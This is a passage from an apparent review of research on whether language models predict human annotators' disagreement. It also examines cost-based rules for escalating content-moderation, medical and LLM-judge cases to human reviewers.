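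Wang and Li also found that the probabilities were closer to the votes than the bare labels were, for every model and both datasets they checked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bare label amounts to a forecast that everyone will agree. On disputed items, almost any hedging moves a prediction closer to the votes, even if the model hedges by the same amount on every item.

### Disagreement among models

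In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models repeat labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers also labeled the texts themselves, without discussing them. They measured disagreement among the models with the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered "yes". The impurity is 0 if the models all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

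In the seven tasks on which the researchers agreed most with each other, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 when the humans were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Gini impurity is about 0.25 when two of the 13 models answer differently from the other 11.

They then recruited 165 crowd workers to label the ten texts per task on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels was 0.14 higher on the texts on which the models had agreed least, so disagreement among models can predict which texts people will disagree about. Repeated runs of a single model could also reveal ambiguous texts, but to varying degrees.

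Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as annotators. Their comparison of the models with a held-out coder supports this in one respect. When the other two coders disagreed, the models matched the held-out coder about two thirds of the time. The labels were yes-or-no, so the held-out coder's label was then the majority label, which a coder chosen at random from the three would also match two thirds of the time. But the human standard was low. The coders had no training or practice round, and in one task they agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

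In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed a law's text or its purpose. For every question, both the annotators and the language models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split 2–1 than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

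However, when three annotators give three different answers, one of them must have chosen "hard to say". The models may therefore have been responding to a shortage of evidence in the opinion, as that annotator was, without predicting disagreement. The instructions also limited this option to cases where the evidence was missing, balanced or contradictory.

### Emotions and reasoning models

The results are much weaker for emotions. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four models which of 28 categories, 27 emotions and "neutral", applied to each of 2,000 Reddit comments. Each comment had labels from three to five people. Each model answered 40 times per comment, and the researchers compared the entropy of its answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller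 and older model trained on the same collection of comments, reached 0.47. (The researchers appear to have drawn the 2,000 comments from the whole collection, so RoBERTa may have seen some of them in training.)

Even this weak correlation didn't always come from variation between repeated samples. For GPT-5.4 mini, it was 0.216 at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, and 0.209 at temperature 1. The model could list several emotions in one answer, so most of its entropy probably came from the length of these lists.

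The models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words. Their answers for gratitude correlated with the human labels at 0.63 to 0.76, but for realization, which depends on context, the correlations were 0.06 to 0.18. Adjusting the models' answers with a separate curve for each emotion reduced their distance from the human labels by 12% to 14% for three models and increased it for the fourth, and RoBERTa's answers were still much closer to the human labels.

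Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers to write out long chains of reasoning. On texts where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the human vote share than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, they came closer in 62%, though they were no better at identifying which texts people disagreed about. Ni and colleagues write in their abstract that this kind of training makes models worse at predicting disagreement, but their evidence for that is clear only for highly disputed texts.

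Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because ordinary chat models usually improved when asked to reason step by step first. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training on problems with a single right answer. They read a sample of 40 texts on which the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's explanation focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's explanation covered how people with different backgrounds might react.

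### Training stated confidence to match the votes

Developers can also train a model to state the vote share as its confidence. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, first fine-tuned a model to give a label, a short explanation that mentions possible reasons for disagreement, and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and confidence scores close to the share of annotators who chose the label. The table gives the average distance between confidence and vote share for Qwen 3 8B.

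| Training | Sarcasm | Positive or negative emotion | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

The full method cut the distance by 18% to 40% compared with training on majority labels, and by 30% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B. At least 64% of each reduction came from including explanations and confidence scores in the training data. The method did not reduce accuracy.

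Much of the remaining distance may come from the small number of votes. If 80% of a population would call a post offensive, a perfect forecast of that share would still differ from the share in a random group of five by 0.13 on average.

The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks. Qwen's distance on offensive posts fell from 0.269 to 0.160 after training on such posts, but only to 0.244 after training on emotions and 0.228 after training on sarcasm. After the sarcasm training, its scores correlated with the votes slightly less well than without any training. A developer therefore needs votes from the task at hand, which most people who use a ready-made model lack.

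### Why the results conflict

Burleigh asked models for the chance that a judgment was correct, Ni and colleagues asked for a vote share, and Inoshita and colleagues asked only for labels. Ni and colleagues call calibration and the prediction of disagreement "orthogonal abilities", so a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

The number of annotators also limits how strong a correlation can be. Three people will agree on a 60–40 comment 28% of the time, and they will split on a 90–10 comment 27% of the time. Suppose half of a dataset's comments divide the population 60–40 and half divide it 90–10, and a model knows exactly which are which. The correlation between its forecast variance and the variance of the recorded votes would be:

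| Annotators per comment | Correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.2 with three to five annotators is therefore less bad than it looks, but RoBERTa did much better on the same comments, with a correlation of 0.47.

Different measures can even rank the same model first and last. On Ni and colleagues' highly disputed texts, the minority share was always between a third and a half, so a program that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 0.17. Every kind of language model they tested had a larger average error than that on every dataset. ModernBERT, a small model they fine-tuned on human votes, had the lowest error on disputed pairs of chatbot answers, at 0.094. But on randomly chosen pairs, the correlation between its forecasts and human disagreement was 0.003. It had apparently learned to give mid-range forecasts but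 not to tell which pairs people disagreed about.

Correlations can also make a model seem better at predicting disagreement than it is. Lu and colleagues report correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 between the share of positive labels their full method predicts and the actual share. A model can score well on this measure just by identifying which texts are positive, and the models trained only on majority labels scored up to 0.73. Inoshita and colleagues correlate the amount of disagreement instead, so their 0.2 isn't comparable.

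For surveys, *Beyond Averages* (2026) distinguishes between matching the average human answer, matching the pattern across versions of a question, and matching the variety in people's answers. A program that always gives the average human answer to each version does the first two perfectly, but its forecasts contain no variety. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, found a similar gap in models that answer questions about pictures. The newer of two models was more accurate (0.84 versus 0.67), but the two models' output probabilities were almost equally far from the human answers (0.44 and 0.45). Calibrating the newer model for accuracy increased this distance.

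### Correlation and representation

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a model represents human disagreement as disagreement. Items that divide people are often hard, so a model makes more mistakes on them, and its confidence will be lower even if it reflects only the chance of a mistake. Burleigh adds that the correlation may have a superficial cause. For example, a long conversation might lower a model's confidence and also take experts longer to judge, even if the model doesn't represent the possibility that they disagree.

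Changing the instructions while keeping the texts the same rules out some of these explanations. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's vague instructions, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models then agreed with the coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other. The length and vocabulary of the texts can't explain this change, so the vague instructions must have caused some of the disagreement for both people and models. This doesn't show that a model given the vague instructions could have predicted how the coders would split.

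Johnson and colleagues' test for photographs would be more direct, because it checks whether showing the model one annotator's label changes its forecast of the next annotator's label. The forecast should change if the model failed to interpret the comment, but not if it already predicts accurately how readers split.

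## Experiments in content moderation: which cases a person should review

Moderators can read only a small share of what people post, so a platform needs a rule for choosing which comments to show them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of readers would call a comment toxic. Whether a moderator should review the comment also depends on how bad it would be to leave up a toxic comment or remove a harmless one, and on what a moderator's time costs.

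### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is toxic. If a missed toxic comment costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a wrong removal costs $C_{\text{wrong}}$, then leaving the comment up has an expected cost of $C_{\text{miss}}\,p$, and removing it has an expected cost of $C_{\text{wrong}}(1-p)$. A platform that acts automatically should choose the cheaper action, so its expected cost is

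$$R(p) = \min\bigl(C_{\text{miss}}\,p,\; C_{\text{wrong}}(1-p)\bigr).$$

This is the decision risk, $R(p)$. If a review costs $C_{\text{review}}$ and always leads to the right decision, it saves $R(p) - C_{\text{review}}$, so the platform should escalate a comment whenever $R(p)$ is greater than $C_{\text{review}}$.

The rule comes from early work on pattern recognition. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived it in 1957, both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a limit on how often the machine may abstain. In the simplest version, both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1. If a review carries a penalty of 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine should decide alone when $p$ is below 0.2 or above 0.8. It therefore makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. With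 a review penalty of 0.3, a person should review cases where $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is the range in Google's advice to publishers who use Perspective.

If each kind of error counts as a loss of 1, the decision risk is highest at a probability of 0.5, so a person should first review the comments on which people are most evenly divided. A review is worthwhile only if it counts as a loss of less than 0.5, because guessing has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

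*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any set of costs. It also proves that ranking cases by expected loss is the best strategy when people can review only a fixed share of them, or when the automatic decisions must stay below a target loss. A platform that can't put a price on a moderator's time can therefore still use decision risk to decide which comments moderators should review first.

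Unequal penalties change that order. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, an audit by Karan Yadav of Google, sets the penalty for a missed harm at 5, a wrong removal at 1 and a human review at 0.5. It treats the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that the comment is toxic.

| Share who say "toxic" | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Decision risk | Saved by a review |
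|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1/6 (about 17%) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The two automatic actions have the same expected loss when $p = C_{\text{wrong}}/(C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{wrong}})$, which is 1/6 here, and a review helps most at that point. Reviews lower the total expected loss when between 10% and 50% of raters say "toxic". A review makes no difference to the total on an evenly divided comment, and raises it by 0.10 on the 60–40 comment, because removing that comment already has a fairly low expected loss.

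These figures depend on what $p$ means. If the right answer is instead the majority label, and the model knows how a large panel voted, then a comment that one rater in six calls toxic is not toxic. Leaving it up causes no loss, and reviewing it would add an unnecessary loss of 0.5. Yadav acknowledges that using the vote share is a modeling choice, and that a 50% share represents a contested split of values, not an even chance of an objective mistake.

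### Reviewing what the model is unsure about

Earlier work on moderation did not weight the two mistakes separately. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, then common practice on platforms, with sending them the comments with the highest $p(1-p)$, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at $p = 0.5$. The researchers trained models on discussion comments from Wikipedia and tested them on Wikipedia and on Civil Comments, where topics and language differ from the training data.

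They let moderators review between 0.1% and 20% of comments, and assumed that a moderator always gives the right label. In that case,

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + (\text{share reviewed}) \times (\text{share of reviews that correct a mistake}).$$

If a model classifies 92% of comments correctly, moderators review 10% of the comments, and the model was wrong about 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 96%.

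Sending moderators uncertain comments raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to this strategy improved the combined system more than any change of model did. As moderators reviewed more comments, the toxicity ranking eventually led them to a larger share of the mistakes, probably because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones. Even then, the combined system separated toxic from harmless comments better with the uncertainty ranking.

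Ranking by $p(1-p)$ gives the same order as Chow's rule when both kinds of error are weighted equally, so this strategy implicitly treats a missed threat and a wrongly deleted joke as equally bad. Kivlichan and colleagues explain the difference between human disagreement and the model's own uncertainty, but for convenience they combine the two into one score. Combining them matters less if moderators always know the right answer, because a review then corrects the model whatever caused the uncertainty.

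Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, estimated disagreement separately. They used Civil Comments with at least ten annotators each, and trained one network to predict both the majority label and the level of disagreement, defined as

$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|,$$

where $a$ is the share of annotators who said "toxic". An even split has a $d$ of 1, and a 60–40 split has a $d$ of 0.8. A comment goes to a moderator if the model can't rule out either label, or if its disagreement might exceed a limit that the moderator sets.

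In tests by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty flagged at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments, along with about 28% of the others. When they set the separate estimate to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, most versions also flagged more than half of the others. A platform that wants to see most disputed comments would therefore also get many clear ones. The moderator's limit is still useful because it lets the moderator choose explicitly how much disagreement triggers a review.

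### An audit with unequal costs

Yadav tested which signal a platform should use when the costs differ. The audit covers 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, with extra comments from the disputed middle range. The model, an anonymized commercial product called "System One" in the paper, outputs probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment. On 56 comments, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 13 of 14 leading language models, though such a small sample can't show they are equally good.

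The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One asked whether the comment was toxic. Six asked about the kinds of toxicity that the dataset records, such as threats, insults and obscenity. Three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person. Yadav derived two signals from the answers:

- Native confidence uses only the main toxicity question. The closer its probability is to 0.5, the less confident the model is, and the sooner the comment goes to a person.
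- The sub-question spread is the average entropy of the answers about the six kinds of toxicity. It is high when several of those answers are close to 0.5, even if the main answer is not.

The table gives results for two goals. The detection score is the chance that a comment from the most disputed quarter ranks above one from the rest. The cost score summarizes the expected cost over every share of comments that the platform might escalate, and lower is better.

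| Order of review | Detecting disagreement | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Sub-question spread | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Oracle | – | 0.417 |

Native confidence was almost no help in identifying comments that people disagreed about. One comment sarcastically thanked someone for demonstrating that they lacked a functioning brain. The model gave "toxic" a probability of 0.96, but only 59% of raters called the comment toxic. On the full dataset, the sub-question spread identified disputed comments better than any other signal, including the confidence of a simple classifier trained on the same comments (0.70).

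The order of the two methods reversed when the goal was to reduce cost. Escalating by native confidence helped, while escalating by the spread was hardly better than choosing at random. This follows from the cost rule, because reviewing an evenly divided comment saves nothing at these costs. A perfect forecaster wouldn't escalate the sarcastic comment either, since removing it has an expected cost of only 0.41.

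Native confidence's score is only about a third of the way from random to the oracle, although Yadav describes it as close to the oracle. Of 15 combinations of costs, native confidence beat the spread in the 12 where a missed harm was at least three times as bad as a wrong removal. The spread won the other three, where a missed harm was twice as bad. The 15 combinations amount to only five separate comparisons, because for any given number of reviews, the price of a review adds the same amount to both strategies' total costs and can't change which one wins.

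### Why native confidence won

The model's native confidence performed best largely because the model was badly calibrated. On ordinary traffic, when it gave "toxic" a probability of 0.97, only 49% of raters agreed on average. Yadav recalibrated the probabilities to match the vote shares and found that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a share of about 24%, which isn't far from 1/6, where the decision risk is highest. The comments the model was most uncertain about were therefore mostly ones that a minority of raters found toxic, and these happen to be the ones most worth reviewing at these costs.

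Three further rankings, all based on the recalibrated probabilities, confirm this:

| Order of review after recalibration | Cost score |
|---|---|
| Closest to 1/6 first | 0.504 |
| Highest decision risk first | 0.505 |
| Closest to 0.5 first | 0.554 |

After recalibration, sending reviewers the comments with probabilities closest to 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing comments at random. Recalibrating the model without changing the escalation rule would therefore have made the system worse. Yadav recommends that anyone with calibrated probabilities rank comments directly by decision risk, because the advantage of native confidence could disappear with different costs or another model.

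However, the recalibrated decision risk did no better than native confidence and stayed just as far from the oracle. Recalibration changes what each score means, but it can't distinguish between comments that the model scored the same. Closing the rest of the gap would take a model that predicts the votes better.

Chow's rule also assumes exact probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. With a raw score of 0.97, the platform would skip the review because the expected cost of removal under the rule is 0.03, but the average cost for such comments was about 0.51.

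### Whether asking changes the decision

This audit assigns each review a penalty of 0.5 and assumes that the review settles the matter, so the calculation leaves out what the reviewer does. Yadav says that escalation shifts authority and liability to a person and may not recover an objective truth, because contested comments may not have one. Whether a review is worth the penalty then depends on why $p$ has its value.

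Suppose the model gives each comment in a large group a 1/6 probability of being toxic because it hasn't learned their slang. One in six is toxic, and any moderator who knows the slang can tell which ones. The decision risk is 0.83 per comment and a review costs 0.5, so reviewing each comment saves the platform 0.33.

Now suppose that every comment in the group really divides readers, with one in six calling it toxic, and that moderators simply follow their own reactions. We can judge the result as the audit does, against the view of a randomly chosen reader. A moderator removes the comment with probability $p$ and leaves it up with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of the moderator's decision is

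$$C_{\text{wrong}}\,p(1-p) + C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-p)\,p = 6p(1-p).$$

At $p = 1/6$ this is 0.83, the same as the decision risk, so the platform pays 0.5 without reducing its risk. At $p = 1/2$ it is 1.5, three times the risk of automatic removal. It is never lower than the decision risk at any value of $p$, because one more opinion can't improve on an accurate forecast of everyone's opinions.

Both groups of comments have the same decision risk, but a review gains 0.33 over its alternative for one group and nothing for the other. Decision risk is therefore only an upper limit on what a review can save before its own cost is subtracted. To know how much a reviewer will save, a platform has to know whether the model is uncertain because it lacks information or because people really disagree, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

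*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general version of this point. The value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from the cases in which the person's answer changes the best action. If a platform would remove a comment at a probability of 50%, a moderator's view matters only if it could bring the probability below 1/6. A view that lowers it from 50% to 30% is informative, but the platform would still remove the comment.

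They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. They treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. In one setting, they weighted one type of error five times as heavily as the other, as in the content moderation audit, so the threshold was also 1/6. The table shows the average gain when a radiologist could review 10% of the images.

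| Order of review | Gain with five-to-one costs | Gain with equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of asking | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Closeness to the threshold for action | 0.097 | 0.074 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| New information expected from the radiologist | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Random | 0.053 | 0.039 |

With equal error costs, the threshold is 0.5, so entropy and closeness to the threshold choose the same images. With unequal costs, ranking by entropy lost about a fifth of the gain. This result supports the cost rule with real second readers rather than an assumed perfect reviewer. Predicting the radiologist's answer clearly helped with equal costs but added little with unequal ones. With five-to-one costs, it tied with closeness to the threshold in 22 of 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The least useful deliberate strategy was to ask where the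 radiologist would add the most information, although a platform might see that as the purpose of expert review.

### Who should decide a contested case

The flat price also leaves out accountability. A platform may want a person to answer for the decision to delete a comment that divides its readers, even if the person is no more likely to be right than the model. The audit doesn't include this benefit, so its cost ranking shows only that disagreement is a bad reason for escalation when the sole goal is to reduce the two error costs.

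A small change to the calculation makes the difference visible. Let an automatic decision have an additional cost of $v \times d$, where $d$ is the disagreement measure of Villate-Castillo and colleagues and $v$ is how much it matters that a person decides an evenly divided case. A review then saves

$$R(p) - C_{\text{review}} + v\,d(p).$$

| Share who say "toxic" | Disagreement $d$ | Saved if $v = 0$ | Saved if $v = 0.25$ | Saved if $v = 1$ |
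|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

The 60–40 comment becomes worth reviewing once $v$ exceeds 0.125, an eighth of the penalty for a wrong removal. If $v$ is 0.5, all comments between 1/6 and 1/2 have the same priority. If $v$ is higher, the evenly divided comments go first. A signal that finds disagreement could then beat native confidence, although nobody has rerun the audit this way.

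No dataset can determine the right value of $v$, because choosing it is a value judgment, like the choice to count a missed harm as five times as bad as a wrong removal. Yadav seems to have some value of $v$ in mind. The paper advises using the sub-question spread if the goal is to bring contested comments to a person for a value judgment, and its ethics statement warns that relying on native confidence can keep satire and reclaimed slurs from reaching the people who should see them.

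A platform can also assign cases to people by how much is at stake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still handle high-risk decisions, such as final appeals when the company has disabled an account. The cost rule supports this without reference to disagreement. If both error costs double, to 10 and 2, and a review still costs 0.5, a review lowers the expected cost at any share between 5% and 75%, which includes the 60–40 case.

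Meta is moving most moderation decisions from human reviewers to AI. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, language models already handle half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers. By the end of 2026, AI is expected to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content.

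### Finding the contested comments

A platform that wants people to decide contested comments still has to find them, and the sub-question spread may not do so reliably, because it worked only with certain questions. The six questions about kinds of toxicity gave a detection score of 0.75, while the three about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets gave 0.52, close to chance. The number of questions doesn't explain the difference, because every set of three drawn from the six did better than the other three.

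The spread's advantage over native confidence also depended on the sample and the model. Yadav compared several systems on 435 comments, half of them toxic by majority label. For System One, the spread scored 0.607 and native confidence scored 0.562, a far smaller gap than on the full dataset. The spread also scored higher for gpt-oss-120b, a general language model (0.663 against 0.582). For Perspective, which learned from vote shares, native confidence was better (0.748 against 0.681).

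The spread failed on a second dataset of 7,599 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The detection score fell to 0.52, although the model could still tell hateful comments from others. Yadav attributes the failure to the questions, which covered kinds of toxicity rather than the reasons people disagree about hate speech. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it with new questions written for hate speech. Until someone does, a platform can't assume the method will work on its own content without checking it against votes.

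Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success on the same corpus with a different method. They gave one language model, GPT-5.4 nano, five sets of instructions, each with a different priority: preventing harm, understanding context, applying community norms, protecting free expression and following the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then converted the justifications into vectors and measured the vectors' average similarity.

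They sorted 1,000 comments by whether at least four of the five versions agreed and whether their justifications were similar. The last column shows how much the human annotators disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decisions | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
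| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

A signal based on these four patterns scored 0.72 for detecting the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most. The model's stated confidence scored 0.61, the split among the five decisions 0.66, and a measure similar to semantic entropy 0.67. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement scored 0.73. The results were similar with two other language models. When all five versions had the same instructions, the patterns lost their advantage over measuring how different the justifications were, so the benefit came from giving the versions different priorities, not from asking five times.

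Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when the versions give similar justifications but reach different decisions, this is a sign of conflicting values, because the versions appear to interpret the comment in the same way. Wawer and Chudziak also suggest automating decisions when the justifications and decisions both agree. But people disagreed considerably about those comments (0.59), much more than about comments on which the versions reached the same decision for different reasons (0.34).

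The similarity results are hard to interpret. Based on the figures in the table, human disagreement averaged 0.76 for comments with similar justifications and 0.64 for the rest. Yet across all comments, less similar justifications were associated with more human disagreement (correlation 0.38). Both results can hold only if the relationship changes direction somewhere along the similarity scale, which the paper doesn't explain.

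The five votes split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that escalated every split would send about three quarters of its comments to people. The number is high partly because of the instructions, since a model told to prevent harm will often disagree with one told to protect speech. A split shows that the decision depends on which priority comes first. Wawer and Chudziak say that the disagreement doesn't prove human-like differences in values.

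One of their examples shows how hard it is to recognize a conflict of values. In it, a commenter complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we built". The versions focused on harm and community norms recommended removing the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it. They cited the same features in their justifications, and the annotators disagreed strongly (0.82). But it is unclear from the comment who "these people" are. Most readers might accept it if they are a government but not if they are an ethnic minority. The split may therefore reflect what Khurana and colleagues call ambiguity rather than a conflict of values.

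Written justifications may also be rationalizations the model produces after it has chosen an answer, so similar justifications don't show that the versions reasoned alike. The experiment tested only whether the patterns find comments that annotators disagree about. No moderator reviewed the comments the method would have escalated, so nobody knows whether the resulting decisions would have been better, or better by enough to justify paying for five model calls per comment.

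## Experiments on abstention, automated judges and medical second opinions

When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, usually at least one of them is wrong, so another doctor's opinion, unlike another reader's reaction to a divisive comment, can correct a mistake. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict which patients doctors would disagree about, so that clinics could seek second opinions for those patients first.

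### Predicting where doctors disagree

A classifier trained on doctors' diagnoses can be used to forecast how much doctors will disagree, by measuring the spread of its output. Raghu and colleagues prove that this method overestimates disagreement on average if doctors have information that the model lacks. For example, two groups of patients might have identical scans, but every doctor can tell from their medical histories that the first group is ill and the second is healthy. The classifier is given only the scans and outputs 50–50, which implies that two random doctors would disagree half the time, when in fact they never disagree. A model trained on the amount of disagreement in each case would correctly predict zero.

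The error equals the variance of the doctors' vote shares among cases that look the same to the model, summed over the possible answers. In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Johnson et al. and Ahdritz et al. estimate the same variance from pairs of labels, and direct prediction also needs at least two labels per training case.

Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for diabetic eye disease. Direct prediction ranked an image with high disagreement above one with low disagreement 78.1% of the time. The best ordinary classifier did almost as well, at 76.6%.

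For a smaller set of images, three doctors discussed each case and agreed on a grade. Raghu and colleagues then tested how well the models could find the images on which the majority of individual doctors differed from this consensus. Direct predictors scored 80% to 81%, and classifiers 78% to 79%. The researchers also ranked the images by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. The direct predictors did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers about as well as one based on four. The researchers did not test whether second opinions would improve these patients' treatment.

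Discussion can resolve some of this disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, doctors' individual grades for an image varied widely, but they agreed on a grade after discussing it. Some disagreement may also arise because individual doctors are inconsistent. Raghu and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists diagnosing tuberculosis disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

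### Abstaining when the crowd would disagree

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, use a forecast of the annotators' votes to decide whether a classifier should answer at all. Their method has four steps:

1. A classifier trained on majority labels outputs its probabilities for a text.
2. A second model, the crowd estimator, predicts how annotators would vote on the same text.
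3. The system measures the distance $D$ between the two distributions and adds the entropy $H$ of the classifier's output.
4. If the total is above a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it gives the classifier's top answer.

The score is therefore

$$s(x) = D\bigl(p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{crowd}}(x)\bigr) + H\bigl(p_{\text{model}}(x)\bigr).$$

Without the entropy term, the system would be confident whenever the classifier correctly predicted how annotators would split. If annotators would split 60–40 towards calling a comment toxic and the classifier also outputs 60–40, the distance is zero, so the system would confidently call the comment toxic. Adding the classifier's entropy of 0.97 bits raises the score to 0.97, and the system is likely to abstain. If the classifier outputs 90–10 instead, the distance (measured as in DistCE) is 0.30 and the entropy is 0.47, for a score of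 0.77.

For pairs of sentences, the researchers trained the crowd estimator on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. They found no hate speech dataset with more than five votes per item, so they trained a separate small network to imitate each of 24 annotators and combined the networks' predictions. Each annotator had labeled more than 2,000 posts in two other collections.

The table compares the best versions of Crowd-Calibrator with a baseline that abstains when the classifier's top probability is low. The score is the average accuracy as the system goes from answering a few items to answering all of them.

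| Test data | Classifier's own confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as the training data | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Sentence pairs, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Sentence pairs, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

The forecast of the crowd added nothing on familiar hate speech data. It helped on the three unfamiliar collections, but each collection's results come from the group of annotators that worked best on it, and a platform couldn't know that group in advance.

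The improvement on ChaosNLI was larger. At 90% accuracy, the system could answer 36% of the items, compared with 8% using the classifier's own confidence. However, the test set had only 312 items, and the crowd estimator was trained on other ChaosNLI items while the classifier was not. To show that the gain comes from the votes and not just from more relevant training data, the researchers would need to compare the method with one trained on the majority labels of the same items.

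Khurana and colleagues note that abstention methods implicitly assume the fallback is more accurate than the classifier. This is reasonable if the classifier has misread a sentence. But if a comment divides its readers, one moderator's reaction can't improve on an accurate forecast of how those readers would vote.

### Judges with a guaranteed rate of agreement

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which a judge decides only if it is confident that people would agree with its choice, and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system abstains.

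They estimate confidence by simulating annotators. The judge sees five example decisions from one person and gives its probabilities for the new comparison, then repeats this with examples from four other people. Its confidence is the highest average probability:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

If the simulated annotators prefer different answers, the average is closer to 50–50 and the confidence is low.

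The researchers then set a threshold using comparisons that people have already judged, starting very high and lowering it step by step. At each step they count how often the judge's confident decisions differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. They stop before this limit exceeds the tolerated rate, $\alpha$. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 confident decisions, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit is just under 8% if it is allowed to be wrong one time in ten. That threshold would be acceptable for a target of 90% agreement.

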